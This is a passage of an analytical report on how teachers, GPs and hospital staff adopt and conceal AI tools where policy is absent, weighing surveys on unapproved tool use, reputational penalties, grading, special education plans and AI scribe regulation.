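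Reports of past behaviour have a different weakness, which is that the results depend on who is asked. The Melbourne and KPMG survey asked employees who used AI whether they had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. Among those whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% had done so, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But the question went only to people who used AI, and where AI is banned, staff who follow the rules have mostly stopped using it or never started. The remaining respondents are disproportionately rule-breakers, so the figure could be 67% even if the ban had stopped most of the workforce from using AI.

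### Unapproved tools in American hospitals

In its December 2025 survey, Wolters Kluwer also asked 256 providers and 262 administrators about unapproved AI tools, whether or not anyone had banned them. About 17% said they had used one, and another 40% had come across one at work but not used it.

Accounts of the survey tend to blur these two figures. Wolters Kluwer's report adds them and presents the total, 57%, as the share who "had encountered or used" an unapproved tool, which a hurried reader could mistake for the share who had used one. The company's press release says 40% had encountered one and rounds the 17% who had used one up to "nearly 20%". It doesn't mention that the 40% had not used the tools, so the users look like part of that 40%.

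Almost half of those who explained their use of unapproved tools wanted to work faster. One in three said they had no approved tool or the approved one could not do what they needed. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the providers who had used such tools and 10% of the administrators. The full report suggests that providers may be more tolerant of risk, but only about 88 of the 518 respondents (17%) had used unapproved tools, so the 26% represents roughly a dozen providers. One respondent in ten had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care. If that figure is a share of the whole sample, more than half of those who used unapproved tools had used them for direct patient care.

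Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in finding that staff turn to risky tools because they lack an approved alternative. It sells UpToDate Expert AI, which competes with free chatbots for clinicians' questions, and its report recommends purpose-built systems and ends with a link to this one. The finding is probably still true of many staff. Petersson and colleagues, who are university researchers, found that Swedish doctors also described using unapproved tools to make up for gaps in official systems. They surveyed only doctors who already used AI, in the winter of 2023–24, so their study is evidence that some doctors have this motive but doesn't show how common it is.

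The wording of the question may also have lowered the 17% figure. The Wolters Kluwer report cites another survey, in which 58% of frontline health staff had used free, general-purpose AI tools for work in the previous month. The two surveys differ in both sample and wording. A nurse whose hospital has no rules on AI could use ChatGPT every week and truthfully say that she has never used an unauthorised tool.

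About 40% of both providers and administrators knew of a colleague who had used an unapproved tool, more than twice the share who admitted using one themselves. This gap does not prove that people were hiding their own use, since several people may have known about the same colleague.

### Why use stays hidden

Free chatbots are easy to hide. The Swedish doctors mostly used ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices, where the hospital's IT department would not see it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees who used AI had concealed it, by avoiding mention of it or by presenting AI-generated work as their own.

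Professionals have some reason to expect that admitting they use AI would hurt their reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and they were less willing to say which tool they had used.

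The second experiment showed that the fear was justified. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one, and they rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. In the third experiment, participants chose whom to hire. Those who did not use AI tended to favour candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to favour daily users.

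Hospital clinicians judge one another in a similar way. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital group, to rate a fictional doctor who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician was randomly given one of three versions of the story. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

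| How the doctor reached the decision | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| With generative AI to check the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| With generative AI as the main aid | 3.79 | 3.71 |

A doctor who used AI only as a check, arguably the careful way to use it, still lost about a point. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. They were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and the story they read concerned a treatment decision, the part of the job on which a doctor's reputation most depends. Clinicians might be more forgiving when AI is used for a letter or a rota, since the penalty disappeared in the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalised emails.

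Researchers disagree about whether using AI harms some workers' reputations more than others'. Reif and colleagues varied the age, sex and occupation of the employees they described and found the penalty regardless. But in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who reviewed identical computer code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. If this also holds in schools and hospitals, an older female nurse would have more to lose by disclosing her AI use than a young male doctor.

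All these judgements were about strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker between people who already know each other's work, as most people in a staffroom do. But if colleagues' opinions matter as much as Lipsky thought, even a weak penalty could matter. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers have particular reason to hide AI use from clients, because clients' public reviews affect whether they get more work. Teachers and caseworkers depend less on clients' ratings and more on their colleagues.

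Almog's experiment shows that the fear of being judged changes behaviour as well as opinions. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with help from AI recommendations and told them an evaluator's feedback would influence who got better-paid repeat work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer about 30.5% of the time. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They held back even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task.

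Almog's freelancers were also right to expect that others would judge them for relying on AI. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The freelancers could not hide their reliance on AI, so they reduced it and did worse work. A teacher preparing lessons at home can keep using AI without others knowing.

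The penalty may fade as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled* argues that using AI reveals less about a person once it is standard practice, and that colleagues also react to what the AI-assisted work achieves. The organisation's culture could also affect the size of the penalty, according to research by the software company Atlassian described in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026). Employees in that research were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even for work of the same quality.

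Reputation is only part of the explanation. A worker who breaks a ban has reason to fear punishment, and one with no guidance may worry that asking for permission will lead to a ban. Managers may also prefer not to ask about AI use, for the reason Evans and Harris gave: not asking leaves the frontline worker to take the blame.

Chatbots can also replace the conversations in which colleagues would learn about each other's habits. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees had used AI tools instead of collaborating with colleagues or supervisors. A new caseworker who would once have asked a colleague how to word a difficult letter can now ask a chatbot without anyone in the office knowing she was unsure.

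### Workers who do not use AI

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Most of them (58%) said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their job. Only 14% said their employer had not approved or allowed AI. Other reasons included preferring to work without AI (19%), not knowing how to use it (14%), distrusting it (12%), and lacking access or not wanting to pay (12%). Distrust was more common in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15% to 20% of non-users gave it as a reason.

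These answers come from people in all kinds of work, many of whom never have to write a report. Frontline professionals may hold back for other reasons. The hospital providers in the Wolters Kluwer survey ranked patient safety and inaccurate output as the two greatest risks of AI. Among the survey's respondents, people who had come across an unapproved tool but not used it outnumbered those who had used one by more than two to one. Some of the non-users may have refused on principle, and others may have had no need for the tool.

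Some professionals, such as the teachers at Streator Township High School who held off from AI, don't use it because there is no rule about it. Clear permission might lead them to start and bring their colleagues' existing use into the open.

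## How teachers decide what AI may do

Teachers whose schools have said little about AI make their own rules, usually one task at a time. A teacher may let a chatbot draft a quiz but mark the answers herself and forbid her pupils to use a chatbot while they take it.

### How much teachers use AI

RAND found that a quarter of American English, maths and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching in the 2023–24 school year. By 2025, 53% of core subject teachers used it, according to eSchool News. K-12 Dive reports a much higher figure, 85% of teachers in the 2024–25 school year, from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how much use counts. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a poll of 11,500 educators by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching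 materials. Of the 80% who used AI, more than a quarter had tried it only once or twice.

AI use also varies by country. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, based on a 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers, found that about one in three had used AI in their work. The share was around 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but below 20% in France and Japan.

Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports results from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys thousands of teachers in England every day. By late 2025, only 12% had never used AI for school work, but only 14% had used it to plan their most recent lesson, and 1% had planned that lesson entirely with AI.

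### Preparing and adapting lessons

*Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the rules teachers make for themselves. It draws on interviews with 22 teachers in a large American school district in spring 2025. The district had adopted AI early, encouraging staff since 2023 to use MagicSchool, a collection of AI tools built for teachers, and some had attended training. But it had no formal policy on AI in the classroom, so teachers knew they could use AI but not where to stop. One science teacher kept using it because, given the district's encouragement, "I won't get in trouble for using it". The district's technology director recruited the teachers by email, and most of them already used AI, so the study is better evidence of how users reason than of how many teachers agree with them.

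When preparing lessons, many of these teachers let AI write a first draft but would not use it without reading it. A middle school teacher said that asking AI for a lesson plan and simply teaching it was "not okay", because relying on AI that much would hurt pupils. A social studies teacher had seen ChatGPT get dates wrong, and a literacy teacher checked almost everything before posting it. For others, professional pride mattered as much as accuracy. One teacher of multilingual pupils asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

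Some teachers limited their use for reasons unrelated to the quality of the lesson. One cut back after reading about how much water AI uses. Another found AI little help with test questions about graphs. This teacher believed that AI mostly couldn't read images, and so described each graph in words to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini could already read images by then, which shows that teachers who work out their own rules can keep following a limitation that no longer exists.

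The rule about reviewing everything is also hard to follow when teachers ask AI about things they don't know, because they may not notice a wrong answer. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 150,000 prompts that teachers typed into SchoolAI, a chatbot platform for schools, in October 2024. The teachers most often asked for information about the curriculum or the subject they were teaching. One asked what a cotton broker was. In the OECD survey, 68% of AI users used it to learn about or summarise a topic, and 64% used it to produce lesson plans or activities.

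Teachers seem to have fewer reservations about using AI to adapt a text they already have. In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues examined about 87,000 American educators who were among MagicSchool's heaviest users. The platform's tool for rewriting texts, for example at an easier reading level, was the second most popular overall and the most popular among elementary teachers. A teacher who knows the original can compare the two versions, and the pupil gets a text they can read. Teachers are often limited here by what the tool does well. A special education teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study had tried to make decodable texts, which use only the spelling patterns a child has learned, and found that AI was not yet good at it.

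### Grading

Many teachers who accept AI for preparation are more cautious about using it to judge pupils' work. A high school social studies teacher in the same study planned to have an AI avatar present lessons by video during absences. This teacher also used AI to start writing feedback, but thought you should still "grade the writing yourself". Unlike a comment, which a pupil can use or ignore, a mark goes on the record.

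Privacy is another reason for teachers to be cautious. One middle school teacher sometimes used AI to help with grading, but he pasted in only the text of the assignment and left out names, personal details and drawings. Because he could not scan and upload the work, he sometimes found it easier to grade it himself.

University staff gave similar reasons in a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company analysed about 74,000 conversations that university educators had with Claude in May and June 2025 and surveyed 22 early adopters at Northeastern University in the United States. One professor had tried having AI grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough". The professor also felt morally obliged to do the grading, because students were paying for a professor's time.

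Estimates of how much teachers use AI for grading range from 4% to 46%, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | AI-using teachers who assess or mark work with it | 26% |
| Wespieser, England, late 2025 | AI-using teachers who use it for marking | 46% |
| THE Journal, 2026 | Educators who cited grading as a use | 4% |
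| Leiva and colleagues, October 2024 | Teachers' prompts about assessment and feedback | 11–17% |
| Anthropic, May–June 2025 | University educators' conversations about assessing students | 7% |

The first two figures include every teacher who uses AI for marking, even rarely. The 4% probably counts people who named grading as their main use, since THE Journal's percentages for different uses add up to less than 100. The last two figures are shares of messages or conversations, so a teacher who plans with AI every day but marks with it once a term adds very little to them.

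The gap between 26% and 46% is harder to explain. Use had grown by late 2025, and it also varies by country. In the OECD survey, 31% of AI-using teachers in Korea used it for marking, compared with 14% in New Zealand, according to School News. "Marking" can also mean anything from deciding a grade to tidying up comments. Wespieser describes teachers' use of AI for marking as limited in depth and concludes that most of their AI use is for other tasks. This is consistent with the 46% only if much of the marking use is occasional or minor.

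Teachers who use AI for assessment may delegate more of the work than they do in planning. Anthropic sorted conversations into augmentation, where the educator and Claude work together, and automation, where the educator hands over the task. Automation made up 48.9% of conversations in the category that includes grading, compared with about 23% for teaching and preparing materials. Yet the Northeastern staff rated grading as the task AI did least well. The people in the survey were not necessarily the people in the conversations, so these findings don't show that professors ignore their own principles. The grading category also includes keeping student records, and the conversations don't show whether professors later changed the marks.

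Schoolteachers, whom Anthropic's analysis left out, sometimes grade in bulk too. Teachers typically sent ten messages in a conversation with SchoolAI's essay grading assistant, more than with most of the other assistants. Leiva and colleagues attribute this to teachers submitting essays one after another. Like most of the American teachers in Gallup's survey, these teachers probably had no guidance on grading with AI. European Union law, however, treats using AI to evaluate learning as high-risk.

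### Letters to parents and special education plans

Among English teachers who used AI, 41% used it for letters to parents and 39% for school reports (55% in primary schools). Teachers who use AI for letters worry more about sounding like someone else than about mistakes. A teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study reviewed every draft because "you still want it to sound like you". Another realised from a change in tone that her principal had started using AI in messages to staff and families.

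One elementary teacher also worried about losing parents' trust. She expected a few "difficult parents" to be very upset if they learned that she used AI, and to conclude that their children were not getting proper support. Her worry was about AI in general, but a letter that doesn't sound like her is one of the few ways a parent might find out.

Special education plans contain much more sensitive information. In the United States, an individualized education program (IEP) sets out the goals and services for a pupil with a disability, and teachers and families maintain it together. In a CDT survey reported by Education Week, 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help with IEPs or accommodation plans for disabled pupils in 2024–25, up from 39% the year before. The survey included 275 special education teachers. If the earlier sample was of similar size, the rise is unlikely to be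 due to chance alone.

Teachers use AI to spot trends in a pupil's progress, summarise these plans and choose accommodations, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025). Summarising a finished plan leaves the decisions with the people who wrote it, but choosing an accommodation, such as extra time in tests, means deciding what the child will receive.

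The teachers' own rules focus on privacy. A high school teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study typed pupils' test scores into Gemini without names or other identifying details and asked what strengths and weaknesses they showed. This protected the pupils' identities, but she was asking AI to do some of a specialist's work of interpreting test results, and removing names doesn't prevent AI from misinterpreting the scores.

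The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that using AI to write individualized education programs (IEPs) could break disability and privacy law and introduce errors and bias, according to K-12 Dive. Education Week adds that AI models learn from writing that represents disabled people's experiences poorly, and that they sometimes invent studies. However, Michigan Public (2026) cites research from the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida in which AI helped special education teachers write IEPs when they used it appropriately. Teachers also have a strong practical reason to try AI, because the paperwork is slow and takes time from teaching.

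### What pupils may use

Teachers often allow themselves to use AI in ways they forbid for pupils. Pupils notice this, and one in Dangol and colleagues' study caught a substitute teacher using ChatGPT and told him, "You're cheating". Teachers can reasonably answer that a pupil's essay is supposed to show what the pupil can do, while a worksheet only has to be good, however the teacher made it.

A middle school teacher in the study allowed AI while pupils were developing a skill and banned it when he wanted to know whether they had mastered it. A special education teacher let her fourth-graders, aged about nine or ten, ask AI to help them word their ideas better but not to write the response for them. She reasoned that many of them could not yet read or write well and would be using AI anyway.

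Some teachers also consider what students can access at home. *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes Valentine Torres, who teaches business at an Indiana high school. To be fair to all her students, Torres does not set homework that requires AI. She also lists the AI tools she uses on the syllabus she shares with parents, and says parents seldom object when teachers are open about it.

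Developers sometimes take the decision away from the teacher. Torres's students used an AI brainstorming tool until its developer introduced an age restriction. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, and its *Claude for Teachers* is open only to educators, so a teacher who prepares a lesson with it cannot have her class use the same tool.

Students also use AI where teachers cannot see them. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports RAND figures showing that the share of American middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. According to K-12 Dive, most students did not consider it cheating to use AI for brainstorming or other purposes besides getting answers directly. Students may therefore break a teacher's unwritten rule without knowing it exists.

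### Judging whether students used AI

Teachers exercise a different kind of discretion when they suspect that a student has used AI dishonestly. *Faculty as street-level bureaucrats* (2025) examines this at a university in the United Arab Emirates through interviews with 17 academics, five of whom ran degree programmes. The university's policy required staff to report any suspected case immediately and allowed only an investigation committee to impose a penalty. But its rules on AI were vague compared with its detailed rules on ordinary plagiarism.

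Fifteen of the 17 did not follow the official procedure. Some gave a warning or asked for another draft, and five let students resubmit. Ten said they could not produce enough proof for a formal case, and several complained about the time it would take. Sympathy mattered too. One lecturer thought of the students as sons and feared that a report would end a young man's career.

At least four academics who handled cases informally lowered grades themselves, which the policy did not allow. One said it was wrong to accuse a student without evidence, but would lower the grade after an unsatisfactory meeting with the student and give zero if the evidence was strong. A student could therefore lose marks over a suspicion too weak for the committee, without the hearing that the committee was meant to provide.

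Detection software made these decisions harder. Ordinary plagiarism software finds passages that match existing texts, so a lecturer can compare the two. An AI detector estimates from patterns in the writing whether a machine produced it, and the lecturer has no original to check it against. One lecturer said the detectors did not work. Another treated a high AI score from Turnitin, a widely used checking program, as a reason to ask students how they had written the piece. The students usually admitted using AI and got a second chance.

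Others relied more heavily on the score. One programme chair said that any score above 20% had to be reported, and that above 30% staff could confirm the plagiarism and decide the grade without a committee. The university's rules on ordinary plagiarism used percentage thresholds for matching text, and staff may have applied the same approach to a score that doesn't measure matching text.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is probably not typical even of this university. In an anonymous survey of its staff, 62% said they followed the formal reporting procedure. The interviewees volunteered from that survey and may have been unusually critical of the rules, while some survey respondents may have claimed to follow a procedure they actually avoided. Some academics avoided the problem by changing the assessment. One moved written assignments into class, and another said that colleagues chose presentations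 because slides are harder to check for AI.

### Why teachers draw different lines

Much of the variation between teachers may come from their schools. *It's The Wild West*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, draws on 30 in-depth interviews with public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 who had no formal policy to follow. It argues that differences in their responses to AI reflected school resources, including training, support from administrators, helpful colleagues and materials, rather than personal attitudes or technical skills.

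The paper combines Lipsky's theory with two ideas from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. One is sensemaking, the process by which people work out what is going on in an unfamiliar situation while already having to act in it. They notice a few clues, compare them with what they know, talk to others, try something and revise their view based on the result. Weick stressed that their explanation has to be plausible enough to act on but need not be accurate. He liked to illustrate this with a story about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way back using a map of the Pyrenees that they believed showed the Alps.

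The teacher who believed that AI couldn't read graphs had a workable but wrong explanation for a bad result. *Make Sense, Not Sensors*, based on focus groups with 206 teachers about AI surveillance in education, found that teachers cared more about whether an explanation of the technology fitted their professional view than about whether it was technically accurate. Colleagues can provide better information, or at least a shared rule. *Initial Moves*, an interview study at an urban elementary school, describes how teachers used peer networks and their sense of professional identity to decide what counted as legitimate AI use before any policy existed.

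Loose coupling means that the parts of an organisation are connected but only weakly affect one another. Weick applied the idea to schools in the 1970s. A principal can announce a new approach to reading while teachers carry on much as before behind closed classroom doors, as Lipsky also observed. Loose coupling lets a teacher adapt to her own class and keeps one teacher's failed experiment from damaging the whole school. But Weick saw that it can also stop a good idea from spreading.

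*It's The Wild West* presents loose coupling less favorably. When administrators leave AI to individual teachers, those in well-supported schools have training and people to ask, while others must decide without that help. The paper identifies three patterns: organizational enablement, organizational constraint and precarious discretion. Its abstract does not define them or give the number of teachers in each. The names suggest schools that help teachers use AI, schools that hold them back, and schools that leave them free to decide but unprotected. As a result, pupils' experiences of AI differ greatly from school to school.

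Other evidence suggests that resources matter. Education Week reports a RAND projection that nearly all low-poverty American districts would have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025, compared with about six in ten high-poverty districts. In the OECD survey, three quarters of teachers who did not use AI said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. Dangol and colleagues found that access to training varied widely between schools in the one district they studied.

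But 30 interviews cannot rule out attitudes as an explanation for the differences. Teachers in Dangol and colleagues' study had the same district rollout, yet some held back because of the environment or because they were happy with their existing lessons. In England, 56% of teachers who had never used AI gave unreliable information as a reason, while only 19% lacked confidence in learning to use it. Training might change some of these teachers' minds, but many of their objections are to the tool itself.

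Administrators may not know how teachers are using their freedom. *Teacher Disclosures of AI Practices in their Work*, based on 30 interviews with staff at one urban elementary school, found that staff talked about AI with trusted colleagues but told administrators little. When deciding what to disclose, they considered whether the use fell within their professional territory, who was asking and how it would look.

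In Dangol and colleagues' study, one special education teacher's boss had told her the year before that she could not use AI, but he later let her show him how to soften an email with ChatGPT. She now does all her AI work through her school account so that she can show the district everything she has done if it ever asks.

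## How clinicians decide which AI tools to use

Doctors whose employers have said nothing about AI mostly choose tools on the advice of colleagues, then set their own limits on how they use them, according to what they think they owe the patient and what might get them into trouble. They still have a professional code, a regulator that can take away their licence and, usually, an organisation that will defend them if a patient sues, but these give little help in choosing between dozens of AI scribes.

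The best evidence on this comes from British general practitioners (GPs), whom researchers have surveyed repeatedly since 2024.

### Which GPs use AI and who supplies it

In summer 2025, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, surveyed 2,108 GPs and held focus groups. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, published that December, found that 28% used AI in their clinical work. Of all respondents, 13% used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. More than half of the users had therefore obtained at least one tool themselves.

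Among those who used AI, 57% used it for clinical notes, 45% for professional development and 44% for administration. Only 28% used it to support clinical decisions, though the focus groups suggested that GPs were testing it for this.

Male GPs were more likely than female GPs to use AI (33% to 25%). The relative gap was wider for tools GPs had found themselves, which 15% of men and 8% of women used, according to RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025). GPs under 35 were the most likely to use tools they had found themselves (15%, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over), but those aged 45 to 54 were more likely than the under-35s to use tools provided by their practice.

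The Nuffield Trust found that GPs who said they worked in deprived areas used AI less than those in affluent areas (27% compared with 35%) and were especially unlikely to have a tool provided by their practice. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found no link between GPs' use of scribes and education or employment levels in the local authority. But a local authority can contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods, so averages at that level may hide the difference.

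Most GPs had heard little about AI from their employers. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 GPs, 25% of whom used generative AI in clinical practice. Of all the GPs surveyed, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it in the past year, 91% said their employer had not prohibited it, and 95% had received no training from their employer. So at least three quarters had an employer that, as far as they knew, neither encouraged nor banned AI.

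However, 44% of the doctors in the same survey were partners or principals, who own and run the practice and so have no employer in the usual sense. If their practice has no AI policy, it is because they and their colleagues have not written one.

Only 3% of the GPs (35 people) said their employer had prohibited generative AI, and this group reported using it more than GPs without a ban. The comparison includes people who did not use AI, so it avoids the main weakness of the Melbourne and KPMG figures on bans. But the group is small, and GPs who use AI may be more likely to find out that it is prohibited.

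Rules also differ by region. The Nuffield Trust's focus groups suggested that some of England's integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local health services, forbade all AI use while others encouraged GPs to try it. Two GPs with the same licence and professional code could therefore have quite different freedom to use the same AI scribe.

GPs' use of generative AI has grown quickly, mostly since January 2025. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of GPs were using it in February 2024. The share was 25% in January 2025, and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that it had reached 52% by January 2026. All three surveys recruited GPs through Doctors.net.uk, an online network whose active members are probably keener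 on technology than the average GP, so the true level may be lower than 52%. But most of the rise is probably real, because the method stayed the same.

### Duty to the patient and fear of liability

Some GPs see no need for an official policy because they already have rules of their own. When Pulse reported the 2025 results in *AI adoption in UK general practice ‘unsupervised and fragmented’, finds study*, one GP commented that doctors get the patient's consent, then read and edit the transcript before using it, and asked whether they needed to wait for 50 pages of guidance. Another thought that most doctors were better than civil servants or managers at deciding what was safe for patients. A third replied that "sometimes we don’t know what we don’t know", giving the example of where a company analyses the data, and advised colleagues to check that their legal cover included AI use.

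Doctors with the same duty follow different rules on asking patients for consent to use AI scribes. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found 141 who used a scribe. Of these, 63% routinely asked patients for consent. One who did not ask reasoned that "it is just a scribing tool", no different from the Dictaphone she had always used for referral letters. Another practice put notices on its doors and desks.

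This is the kind of conceptual question Moor described, because the answer depends on what a scribe resembles. A doctor dictates into a Dictaphone after the patient has left, whereas a scribe records the patient's own voice and usually sends it to a company's computers. NHS England later took a position between the two GPs and their more cautious colleagues. Under its April 2026 guidance, clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's care but must be open about using it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The practice with the notices had already reached roughly the same position on its own.

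Fear of liability is widespread and does not seem to depend on who supplied the tool. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 80% of GPs who used a tool from their practice worried about professional liability, as did 80% of those who used their own. The shares worried about clinical errors were 69% and 70%. A practice's approval seems to do little to reassure its doctors, perhaps because they expect to be held responsible for mistakes either way.

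GPs who did not use AI worried more than those who did, and 89% of non-users were concerned about liability. Worry may have kept some of them from starting, but using AI without trouble may also make doctors less worried.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues analysed the comments that 611 GPs added to the January 2025 survey. Several had set limits on particular uses. One used AI very little, and not in direct patient care, because of data protection and regulatory concerns. A frequent user of ChatGPT found it very useful but said it needed "sense checking" and could make overstretched staff complacent. Another GP, whose first language was not English, used AI to improve the language in their communication with patients.

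Most commenters (72%) had never used generative AI in practice, so the comments are better evidence of what puts doctors off than of how users decide. One non-user asked "Who is medicolegally responsible?" and another called the subject a "total minefield".

### Advice from colleagues and advertising

Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs about AI scribes in September and October 2025. The table shows how the 240 current users and 136 former users had chosen their scribe. They could give more than one reason.

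| Reason for choosing a scribe | Current users | Past users |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague recommended it | 63% | 70% |
| The practice commissioned it | 26% | 13% |
| Own choice after hearing about it | 20% | 24% |
| The regional health board commissioned it | 13% | 6% |
| Advertising on social media | 13% | 10% |
| The supplier approached them | 10% | 4% |

A colleague's recommendation was by far the most common reason for starting to use a scribe among both current and past users, which is consistent with Lipsky's account of colleagues' influence. But current users were about twice as likely as past users to have used a scribe that their practice had commissioned. Lack of support from the practice was the most common reason for stopping (32%), followed by liability and other legal issues (28%). Colleagues seem to persuade GPs to start using scribes, but the practice seems to have more influence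 on whether they continue. Some of the difference in commissioning could also be due to timing, if practices had only recently begun to buy scribes.

GPs who train new doctors were more likely than other GPs to have used a scribe (79% compared with 55%). Trainees may therefore learn to write notes with AI from the person who assesses them, regardless of official guidance.

Chatbots also spread by word of mouth. In a 2026 editorial, *GenAI and clinical decision making in general practice*, Allen writes that GPs regularly suggest "ask ChatGPT" when they discuss difficult cases over coffee. Citing anecdotal evidence, Allen says GPs use chatbots to check treatment plans, interpret blood results and get second opinions on photographs of skin lesions. Some run a "shadow consultation" afterwards to see whether they should have done something differently.

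A colleague can reliably say whether an AI scribe saves time and writes good notes, but probably not where the recordings go. Doctors would also have trouble finding this out themselves. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of 121 scribe products, found that 88 had a statement on data protection, but that suppliers rarely published evidence to support it. For 51 of the products, doctors had to contact the company or arrange a demonstration to get access, so they would have to deal with the supplier before they could compare the product with others.

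### AI scribes before approval

Doctors adopted AI scribes faster than the NHS could decide what to do about them. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance for organisations that wanted to introduce them. Two months later, its national chief clinical information officer warned in a letter that scribes that did not comply with NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The officer added that suppliers who had not met basic NHS standards were approaching NHS organisations directly.

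A letter told staff not to use non-compliant AI scribes. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, explained to its members that any scribe that summarised a consultation needed at least Class 1 status, the lowest-risk category of medical device. Patient Safety Learning (2025) quotes the letter's warning that individual clinicians, as well as hospitals and practices, could be liable for non-compliant scribes.

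There is little sign that the letter changed much. In Derksen and colleagues' survey three months later, only 12 of the 136 past users said they had stopped because of an official request. The 240 current users may have been following the letter, since some scribes complied with it and the survey did not check which scribes each practice had assessed.

The survey's estimate that 40% of GPs were using a scribe is probably too high. Blease and colleagues had found 14% in August 2025. About 16% of GPs in the Nuffield Trust's survey that summer used any kind of AI for clinical notes, and even in January 2026 only 21% of GPs in the Doctors.net.uk survey used AI to write notes during consultations. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. A patient representative who advised them had warned that a survey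 on scribes might attract doctors who liked scribes.

Official policy then moved towards what GPs were already doing. In January 2026, NHS England urged health providers to adopt scribes and published a list of 19 suppliers who had certified their own compliance, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). In July, the British medicines and devices regulator decided that some scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise and draft letters for a clinician to review were not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). A GP who had stopped using such a scribe a year earlier because it lacked Class 1 status had followed a rule that no longer applied. These scribes still had to meet the requirements on safety and data protection.

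The regulator still treats a scribe as a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis or treatment. But the manufacturer states that intended purpose, and doctors decide how they actually use the product. Among the current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues, 9% used scribes to help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting diagnoses. These GPs may have been using a documentation tool for diagnosis, which an official list of approved products would not show.

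Australia has a similar problem. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the country's regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. No supplier had registered its product as one, and the suppliers relied on disclaimers instead. A doctor who chose one of the eight was using an unregistered medical device and may have had no reason to suspect it.

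AI scribes make serious mistakes. When Blease and colleagues surveyed users in August 2025, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors they found as significant or critical. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. One scribe left "null" out of a test result, and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

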